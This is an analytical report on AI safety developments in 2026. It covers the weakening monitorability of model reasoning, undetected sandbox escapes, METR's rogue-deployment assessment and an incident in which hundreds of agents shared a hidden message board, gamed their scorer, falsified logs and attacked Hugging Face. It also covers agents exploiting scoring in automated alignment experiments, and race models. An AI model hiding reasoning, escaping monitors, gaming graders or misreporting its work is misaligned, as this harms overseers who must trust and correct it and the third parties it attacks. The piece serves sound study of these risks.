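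When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it warned that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). To test this, OpenAI gives a monitor only the model's instructions and written reasoning, then measures how much misbehavior the monitor catches (*Astra is hard to monitor*). The company told reporters that it had not intended the change. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*).

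AISI's researchers confirmed the trend across several models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had anticipated. The Chinese news site Ifeng gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026):

- Without writing any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed only problems of about 6 minutes.
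- When told to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did so more reliably than older ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.
- In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an AI agent can reach), Claude Mythos 5.2 got out undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, against less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor saw only its actions and not its reasoning.

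The 45% figure comes from a test in which AISI told the model to escape and used a version without its usual safeguards. It also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. With those runs included, the model escaped undetected about 16% of the time (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

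The first result is the most worrying because it came earlier than forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for how long a task Astra can do without written reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had expected models to reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI found that models that are better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it down, as can models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over its reasoning. Developers can avoid some of this by rejecting architectures that hide reasoning and by keeping graders away from the chain of thought, because a model graded on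 its reasoning learns to write reasoning that scores well. Anthropic has disclosed that it exposed its models' reasoning to quite a lot of grading pressure, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But no developer will stop making models better at predicting text, because most of the models' ability comes from it.

### What METR found inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined how dangerous the AI agents working inside four leading companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) already were. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI. METR then asked whether the agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It considered their means (what they are able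 to do), motive (whether they would try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed).

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. A company that looked for one could probably have shut it down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

The companies had a good deal of control over the process. Any of them could have dropped out without the public finding out, and METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR could still publish without the companies' approval, which earlier arrangements had not always allowed.

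### The attack on Hugging Face

Four months later, OpenAI lost control of hundreds of its agents. The company was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them shared an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings for the week of July 7 to 13.

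1. An agent decided that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up the message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 others had posted there.
2. The agents soon found a general way to work out the answers without doing the exercises. They could simply have handed these in, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject an answer that they had plainly got by cheating.
3. They spent days on joint projects to fool the scorer. Some agents agreed to fail their own tasks so that the others could learn how it worked.
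4. Hundreds used a weakness that one agent had found to get data from Hugging Face and look for deeper access.

The investigators could read the agents' reasoning, which gave them fairly direct evidence of motive. The agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Less often, they wanted to steal answers to particular tasks. In at least 7% of the transcripts, the agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, again to fool the scorer. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

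This looks a lot like the grader-pleasing that Højmark and colleagues measured in the same month, but on a much larger scale. Nobody had given the agents a goal that involved Hugging Face. They were trying to get a high score, and attacking another company became a step towards it. One reader of Cotra's account suggested that "rogue" may be the wrong word for a system that is just trying very hard to complete its task. That may be right about motive, but the motive doesn't reduce the harm to the company attacked.

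In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of the investigators, lists what she had got wrong beforehand. She had expected a few separate escapes but found an organization whose main message board collected over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. She had also expected agents to look after their own tasks, but many worked for the "collective" with nothing to gain themselves. Six months earlier, a typical incident was one agent editing the tests that its code had to pass. To her, the attack feels more than halfway from that kind of incident to a full AI takeover. In late August, she thought agents would probably be able to set up a persistent, hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months. Her estimate is partly intuitive, and another reader pointed out that most of the ways an AI could seize power would not be available that soon. She describes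 a slower process, in which hidden agents bring newer models into the group, weaken the company's monitoring and gain influence as the company hands over more of its work.

OpenAI's agreement with the investigators limited the investigation to that one week and excluded the question of how well its safeguards had worked. But OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards from May and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after July 13. OpenAI may not have been much more careless than its competitors. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that Anthropic has avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck.

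### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic publishes its own estimates of the risk from its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe by acting on their own. In August 2026, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), though it thought the evidence might still have supported the old rating.

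The reasoning behind the new one, set out in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is a chain of claims:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they keep hidden.
- The faults that Anthropic knows about are unlikely to do great harm.
- A severe fault that shows up everywhere but that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, judging by earlier models, by the way Anthropic trained these ones and by its tests of them.
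- A severe fault that shows up only in particular situations is harder to rule out, but the expected harm from it is low.
- If one of these claims turns out to be wrong, monitoring and security would probably stop the harm. Anthropic considers this only "somewhat likely" for a fault that shows up everywhere and that nobody has noticed.

The claims support one another, which is sensible, but several share a weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it thinks. If they do, the tests for hidden abilities and hidden faults could both be wrong in the same direction. The company also disclosed a case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources, according to Mowshowitz.

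METR's reviewers agreed with the rating but not with much of the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk as of July was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

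The low rating depends mainly on the models' limited capability, which is unreliable protection when they are improving this quickly. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, this reason for the rating is also disappearing about twice as fast. To keep the rating, Anthropic would have to show that its models are aligned or that its safeguards would hold if they were not. The reviewers found its evidence weak on both points.

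### Whether present success carries over to superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that today's good behavior is almost no evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behavior scores well, rather than designing its goals, and many different sets of goals would produce the same scores. Those goals lead to different behavior when circumstances change. For example, evolution gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar provided energy, and people then invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Becoming superintelligent would be an extreme change of circumstances for an AI system, because it could then do things it never could before, including taking power from the people who might correct it.

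They conclude, as Bostrom did, that control has to work the first time, and they compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but they can't reach it to repair a fault that appears only in space.

Their argument predicts good behavior from a model that is not yet able to take over, so a long record of good behavior hardly counts against it. This also makes the argument hard to test. The events of 2026 fit it in part. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had goals that nobody intended, and those goals led to damage once the agents had the means. But the failure came early, while OpenAI could still do something about it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien stress how long OpenAI took to disclose it. Agents began breaking loose inside the company in May, and it disclosed this only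 at the end of July.

The optimists, many of whom work at AI companies, think that faults will keep appearing in weaker systems first and that developers can fix them there. They also expect present methods to improve with scale, because a more capable model better understands a written description of good behavior and is better at grading and monitoring. AI systems may also do much of the alignment research. Some of this year's evidence supports the optimists. Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI looked again at the hacking exercise, and Mythos 5.2 usually refused to escape even though its testers had told it to. The companies have also reacted to failures. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety.

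Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, thinks well of current models but remains very worried about future ones. He uses a chart by his colleague Chris Olah that shows how hard AI safety might be, from trivial, through as hard as the steam engine or the Apollo program, to possibly impossible. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same distinction in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If the problem is hard but Anthropic's approach can solve it, the company mainly needs to carry out that approach better. If the problem is much harder than that, the outlook is grim whoever is in the lead.

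How well a model is controlled depends largely on whether fixes remove the cause of a fault or only the visible behavior. When a developer catches a model cheating and penalizes it, the model may learn not to cheat, or it may learn only to avoid cheating where the grader can see. The optimists' case requires that models usually learn not to cheat, and that this remains true as they improve. Yudkowsky and Soares expect hidden cheating to become more common as models get better at telling when someone is watching.

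| What to watch | Would favor the optimists | Would favor Yudkowsky and Soares | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct when nothing suggests a test | as good as in obvious tests | clearly worse | Anthropic and AISI disagree |
| Sensitivity to what the grader wants | shrinks with safety training, and stays small in larger models | grows despite safety training | grew in o3, without safety training |
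| Faults that developers have corrected | stay corrected in later models and new settings | come back in less visible forms | cheating grew from single agents to about 1,200 in six months |
| How failures come to light | the developer's monitors catch them before any damage | outsiders or later searches find them | Anthropic found a January break-in in August |
| Whom the agents try to deceive | mostly automatic scorers, and less over time | increasingly people | mostly scorers |

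Overall, the last column is worse than an optimist would have hoped, but nothing in it rules out a lasting fix. The second row may be the easiest to settle, because OpenAI and Apollo could repeat their experiment on models that have had full safety training.

These observations are informative only while models are fairly bad at hiding misalignment. A model that recognized every test and controlled everything it wrote would look as good as an aligned one in nearly every row, and only a reliable way of reading its internal workings could expose it. Cotra guesses that agents may be able to keep a deployment hidden from their own company by about the end of February 2027.

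## Whether AI can speed up safety research enough

Most people who think developers can solve the control problem in time expect AI to do much of the work. Developers would build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert, make sure it is trustworthy, and run many copies of it to work out how to align its successors. This approach is called automated alignment research, and people would still set the aims and check the results.

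The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), explains why automating alignment research might be easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. A trustworthy superintelligence would be an excellent alignment researcher, so building a trustworthy expert-level researcher can't be harder than building the superintelligence, and is probably much easier. With such a researcher's help, people could work out anything they could have worked out alone, only faster, and they might succeed where they would have failed alone. Each generation of AI would then help align a slightly more capable one, up to superintelligence.

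### OpenAI's four-year plan

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced that it would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, would lead the team, and the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's first goal was to build a roughly human-level automated researcher. It meant to use AI to help people judge work that was too hard for them to judge unaided, search the resulting model for faults, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI said a solution had to include evidence that would convince other experts.

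The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never got close to the promised share (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%, and its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

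This is weak evidence against the method, because OpenAI barely tried it. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. Leike later joined Anthropic, where he and his colleagues gave the same problem to AI agents.

### Nine Claude agents and a weak teacher

In weak-to-strong supervision, researchers train a strong AI model on examples labeled by a weaker one, which gets many of the labels wrong. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for an AI system more capable than they are. At worst, the strong model learns to copy the weak model's mistakes, but at best it performs as well as if every label had been right.

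Researchers measure the result by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, and the student would get 80% if it trained on correct labels. If the student gets 75% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75.

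Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. The student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum, a store of code and a server that scored their attempts. They came up with their own ideas, tested them and read each other's results. After 800 agent-hours they had reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

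The agents did best with a little guidance. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as trying interpretability tools. Without these suggestions, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Making them follow a fixed sequence of steps also hurt their progress, because they could no longer run a small test before committing to a large one.

The 0.97 overstates how well the methods work, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts and so tune their methods to the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how the two best methods did on other tasks. The first scored 0.94 on checking mathematics but only 0.47 on checking code, which was still double the human result. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse at code.

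Anthropic also tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, but the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. (Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78.) The team suspects that the way of drawing out the model's preferences was too simple. The other methods might still work on production models, but the original experiment used tiny models, and the agents tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they were given.

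They exploited quirks of the scoring as well:

- On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher.
- On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.
- Some agents trained the same model many times with different random settings, kept the luckiest version and used it to train the next.
- Some extracted the hidden answers from the server by changing one prediction, resubmitting and seeing whether the score went up.

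Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. But none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. Three months later, OpenAI's agents did a harmful version of the same thing to Hugging Face.

### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's follow-up in August 2026 was closer to the everyday work of an alignment team. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to fix ten faults in small AI models, including deception, power seeking, cheating on tasks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. The agents could train the faulty model for about 30 minutes per attempt but could not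 train it to copy a better-behaved model.

The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the model's original behavior and perfect behavior it closed on three to five public benchmarks. They combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark showed no improvement. They also threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

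The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for cheating on tasks). Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% over several runs, while six proposals from human safety researchers closed an average of 20%. This comparison makes the agents look better than they were. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, whereas the agents tried more than 150 methods and kept the best. The best human proposal on deception was also far better than the average one, and Claude's best method beat it by only 20%. The agents probably did better because they could make hundreds of cheap attempts and see a score after each. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and Anthropic paid the researchers $150.

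More impressively, the fixes worked beyond the benchmarks and models they were developed on. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The fixes also reduced nearly all of the faults when an AI auditor tried to provoke them over several turns of conversation. Using several benchmarks at once seems to have been essential, because agents that used only one found nothing that generalized.

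Chen and colleagues also tried something close to the plan by having a weaker model align a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training.

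That is a remarkable result for two and a half days' work, but the two models were almost equally capable, at 156 and 158 on the Epoch index. People supervising a superintelligence would face a much wider gap in capability. The researchers measured only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. They also did not test whether the improvement would survive much more reinforcement learning, the kind of training during which OpenAI's o3 increasingly came to follow its grader.

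The agents cheated less than in April, or at least the researchers caught less of it. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and in most of these the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, though later models may not.

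### The part that stays slow

Suppose that human researchers would need 20 years to make superintelligence safe (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one), and that AI can do 80% of the work ten times faster. AI would cut 16 years of work to 1.6 years, but the other 4 years of work would take as long as before, for a total of 5.6 years. Even if AI did its share instantly, the research would still take 4 years.

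By Amdahl's law, if AI speeds up a share *p* of a 20-year task by a factor of *s*, the whole task takes 20 × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) years.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 years | 10.1 years | 10 years |
| 80% | 5.6 years | 4.2 years | 4 years |
| 95% | 2.9 years | 1.2 years | 1 year |
| 99% | 2.2 years | 5 months | 2 months |

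Beyond a certain point, giving AI a larger share of the work saves more time than making it faster. If AI does 80% of a 20-year research program ten times faster than people would, doubling its speed saves about ten months, while raising its share to 90% saves almost two years. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast leaves two years until AI research is automated. To finish the program by then, AI would have to do more than 90% of the work, however fast it was.

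The slow remainder is mostly judging results that have no automatic score. In both Anthropic experiments, a computer scored each attempt, which is why the agents could make so many. Somebody still had to decide whether those scores measured anything important. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations. More people could share the judging, so the remainder might take less than 4 years. It could also grow, because a thousand AI researchers produce far more results to judge than a hundred people do.

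The same calculation applies to research that makes AI more capable, where automatic scores are easier to get. Suppose AI can take over 95% of that work but only 80% of safety research. If it does its share ten times faster, capability research speeds up about sevenfold and safety research less than fourfold. If it does its share a hundred times faster, the speedups are about 17-fold and 5-fold. On these assumptions, making AI faster at research puts safety further behind. Chen and colleagues raise a similar worry that some of the more serious faults may appear only when agents work for days on end, so each test of a fix would also take days.

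### How honest AI researchers could still be wrong

Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at AISI, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automating alignment research could end in disaster even if the AIs doing the research never tried to sabotage it. They are concerned with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

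The most important of these is deciding whether the next model is safe to use. Nobody can directly measure whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and probes of its internal workings. They must then judge how much weight to give each result and combine the results into one estimate of the risk.

Combining the results of safety studies is hard because the studies may share an assumption. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of being secretly misaligned, and ten studies all find nothing wrong. An aligned model would always pass each study, and a misaligned one would pass half the time. If the studies are independent, a misaligned model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so the risk of misalignment falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, so that a model that passes one passes them all,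 they provide no more evidence than a single study, and the risk falls only to 33%. A company that treated them as independent would then underestimate the risk more than 300-fold, even if each paper was correct about its own results.

Human scientists make this kind of mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, while separate human laboratories tend to make different mistakes. Training an AI researcher on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Some of its errors would also be too strange for a reviewer to think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it was being tested. Current models also overstate what they have done. GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks 29% of the time.

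Science usually recovers from bad judgment because later experiments expose it. Physicists believed for decades that light traveled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. In alignment research, the experiment that exposes the error could be the release of a misaligned superintelligence. Kokotajlo made a similar point to 80,000 Hours in July, saying that developers get no fast feedback from a system that hides its faults.

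### Whether checking is easier than inventing

Leike's answer to this kind of objection dates from *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which argues that "evaluation is easier than generation" in alignment research, as in many other fields. A mathematician can check in a day a proof that took years to find. If alignment research is like that, a few people can supervise an enormous number of AI researchers. The April experiment gives this argument some support, since Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them.

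In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike adds that people only need an AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to align a superintelligence for them. They could read its work because it would be no more than human-level and in their own field. He also says decisions requiring research taste take up very little of an alignment researcher's time. If he is right, the share of the work that AI can't speed up could be nearer 5% than 20%. At 5%, a tenfold speedup of the rest would cut the 20-year task to 2.9 years.

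But the way researchers spend their time now may be a poor guide to how long checking AI work would take. They mostly judge the work of colleagues who think as they do and are trying to get it right. They couldn't assume either of these things about AI colleagues, so judging would take longer. Leike himself reports that his team made little progress in 2025 on getting models to do hard fuzzy tasks, although it worked on the problem for much of the year. Carlsmith notes that alignment researchers still disagree about which existing research is any good, which suggests that checking it isn't easy.

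Carlsmith's better reply is to start with research that people can check. He distinguishes work that aims to improve a number, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual work such as philosophy, where the only test is to think and argue about it. People have a good record of judging the first two kinds but a poor record of judging the third. He is cautiously optimistic that the first two are enough to produce a trustworthy expert-level AI researcher. Copies of it could then test ways of checking research, for example by having two AI systems debate a question in front of a non-expert and seeing whether the non-expert reaches the answer that experts know to be right.

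If this worked, it would also speed up the slow remainder, but nobody has shown that it works. Bowkis and colleagues want similar experiments, but they point out that most existing methods break a hard question into easier ones and assume that the answers fit neatly back together. The results of ten studies don't fit together that way if the studies share a hidden assumption.

### Whether the AI researchers would be trustworthy

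The plan is also circular. A misaligned AI doing research might do good work on making AI more capable and quietly do bad work on making it safe, so people would need to solve much of the alignment problem before they could rely on its help. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), quotes critics who call this an "ordering error".

He sees three ways round it. The first expert-level AI researchers may not be schemers at all, particularly if they arrive soon and resemble current models, which he thought very unlikely to be scheming. If they are, developers may be able to detect it and train it out. Failing that, people could use AI researchers that they don't trust, but only for work that they can check thoroughly. Carlsmith finds this last option frightening and would want it to be temporary. (He now works at Anthropic, as he discloses in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*,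 but writes for himself.)

The attack on Hugging Face partly supports his view, since the agents were mostly trying to get a high score. But an AI that does safety research to get a high score is also dangerous if people can't tell good research from research that merely looks good.

Carlsmith argues more broadly that refusing AI's help would be worse, because safety work done only by people would fall hopelessly behind AI research that runs in a self-reinforcing loop. He therefore wants a second loop, in which AI that is safe to use helps people make the next generation safe. Besides helping with alignment research, AI could secure computers against rogue systems, forecast risks and help rivals check that they are all keeping an agreement. These uses matter because the second loop has to either outpace the first or restrain it.

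The best time to use AI for safety research is what Carlsmith calls the sweet spot, when AI is capable enough to improve safety enormously but can't yet overpower humanity. He doubts that it will last long and thinks it may never come. The AI of late 2026 probably can't overpower humanity, but so far it has made a large difference only to research whose results can be scored. If the sweet spot is about to begin, it would come just as AI becomes able to speed up its own development, which is why Carlsmith thinks slowing down would be most valuable then.

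### Months, years or decades

Kokotajlo thinks that a few months of safety research would almost certainly not be enough, even if expert-level AI did it. He expects developers to run into problems on the way to superintelligence that force them to stop, reconsider and sometimes restart training with a different design, and these delays would add up. Making the AI safe may also take extra time. He guesses that the work will probably take more than a year. If humans did all the research, he thinks even a decade would probably be too short.

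He is more hopeful about a world with a billion aligned AI researchers that think at 100 times human speed, and finds it plausible that they could solve the problem in a few years. Each would do a century of thinking in a year, so if they still needed a few years, either the problem would be extraordinarily hard or most of the time would go on work that faster thinking can't speed up, such as long experiments and repeated training runs.

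Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, allow for a much longer wait, potentially decades, before anyone could build superintelligence safely. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Carlsmith, the institute's leaders don't think people should attempt the problem at all at their present level of ability. At the other extreme, Leike wrote in January that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight", though he too warned there might not be much time to use it.

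Kokotajlo's few years begin only when expert-level AI researchers exist and people have good reason to trust them. By then, AI would be close to improving itself without human help. Unless developers slow down at that point, as they do in the international deal he proposes, the alignment research would have to happen during the intelligence explosion. He expects that, as things stand, people will not solve the problem in time.

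## How competition cuts the time for safety

A developer with close rivals may feel unable to slow down for alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that racing developers also make poorer use of the time they have. Companies put more of their people and AI agents on capability and on fending off rivals, which leaves fewer for safety research. Much of that research also loses its value, because testing a model for danger only helps if the developer is willing to hold back a model that fails.

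### The precipice model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety several teams would give up while competing to build the first powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
- Each team chooses its level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins.
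- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The enmity *e* is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

If *μ* is large, the teams can differ widely in ability, and the most capable one usually wins even if it takes full precautions. If *μ* is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable and the most reckless one wins, so none of them takes any precautions.

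The paper then solves for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose *n* teams know nothing about anybody's capability, not even their own. A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. These effects balance when every team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that exceeds 1, every team chooses full safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them.

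Armstrong and his co-authors derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas with *μ* = 2, so the largest possible gap in capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
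| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%. The risk falls because only teams that know they are weak take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

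More surprisingly, knowing the teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, and usually it wouldn't. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ. The runner-up can win only by being less safe than the leader by at least Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up gets (1 − *e*)*s* by letting it win and at most *s* − Δ by overtaking it. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the safest the leader can be without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 limits the leader to 30% of full safety, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

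In 2013, the three authors thought real AI teams were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today, outside groups rank each new model within days of its release, so the race looks much more like the last column. That doesn't make secrecy a good policy because, as the paper notes, hiding progress makes it harder for teams to trust each other, and trust reduces enmity.

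The model leaves out a good deal. It holds each team's capability fixed, so no team can steal another's work. In the model, only the winner's AI can do harm, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the middle of the race. The model also fixes how much safety slows a team, although research can reduce the delay and rivals can share the results. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal. Most seriously, the model gives teams no choice about whether to race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that it doesn't explain why a country would invest in the race at all.

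### The trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma in which each state can choose to stay out. Both sides do best if both hold back, but each will race if it expects the other to. The paper's illustrative payoffs are as follows.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
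| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

(The paper's own table puts the column player's payoff first in each pair. Someone who read it the usual way round would find a different game, in which holding back always pays.)

If China holds back, the US gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If China races, the US gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. It is therefore stable for both sides to hold back or for both to race, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the US, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, so *p* must be above 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, neither side needs to trust the other much to prefer holding back.

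The result depends on racing alone being worth only 2. Katzke and Futerman derive that low value from the assumption that makes racing attractive, which is that superintelligence would let its owner overpower every other military. It could do that only if it improved too quickly for anyone to respond. Such rapid improvement would also make it hardest to control, and losing control of such a system would be catastrophic. The prospect of that much power might also lead a rival to attack before the system was finished. If the system worked, whoever commanded it could use the same power to overthrow their own government.

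Someone who doubts this will value winning more. If racing alone is worth *T*, holding back is the better choice only when *p* is above 1/(11 − *T*).

| Value of racing alone | Chance of the other side's restraint needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | above 11% |
| 6 | above 20% |
| 9 | above 50% |
| more than 10 | no chance is high enough |

Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Neither side can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless something changes the payoffs.

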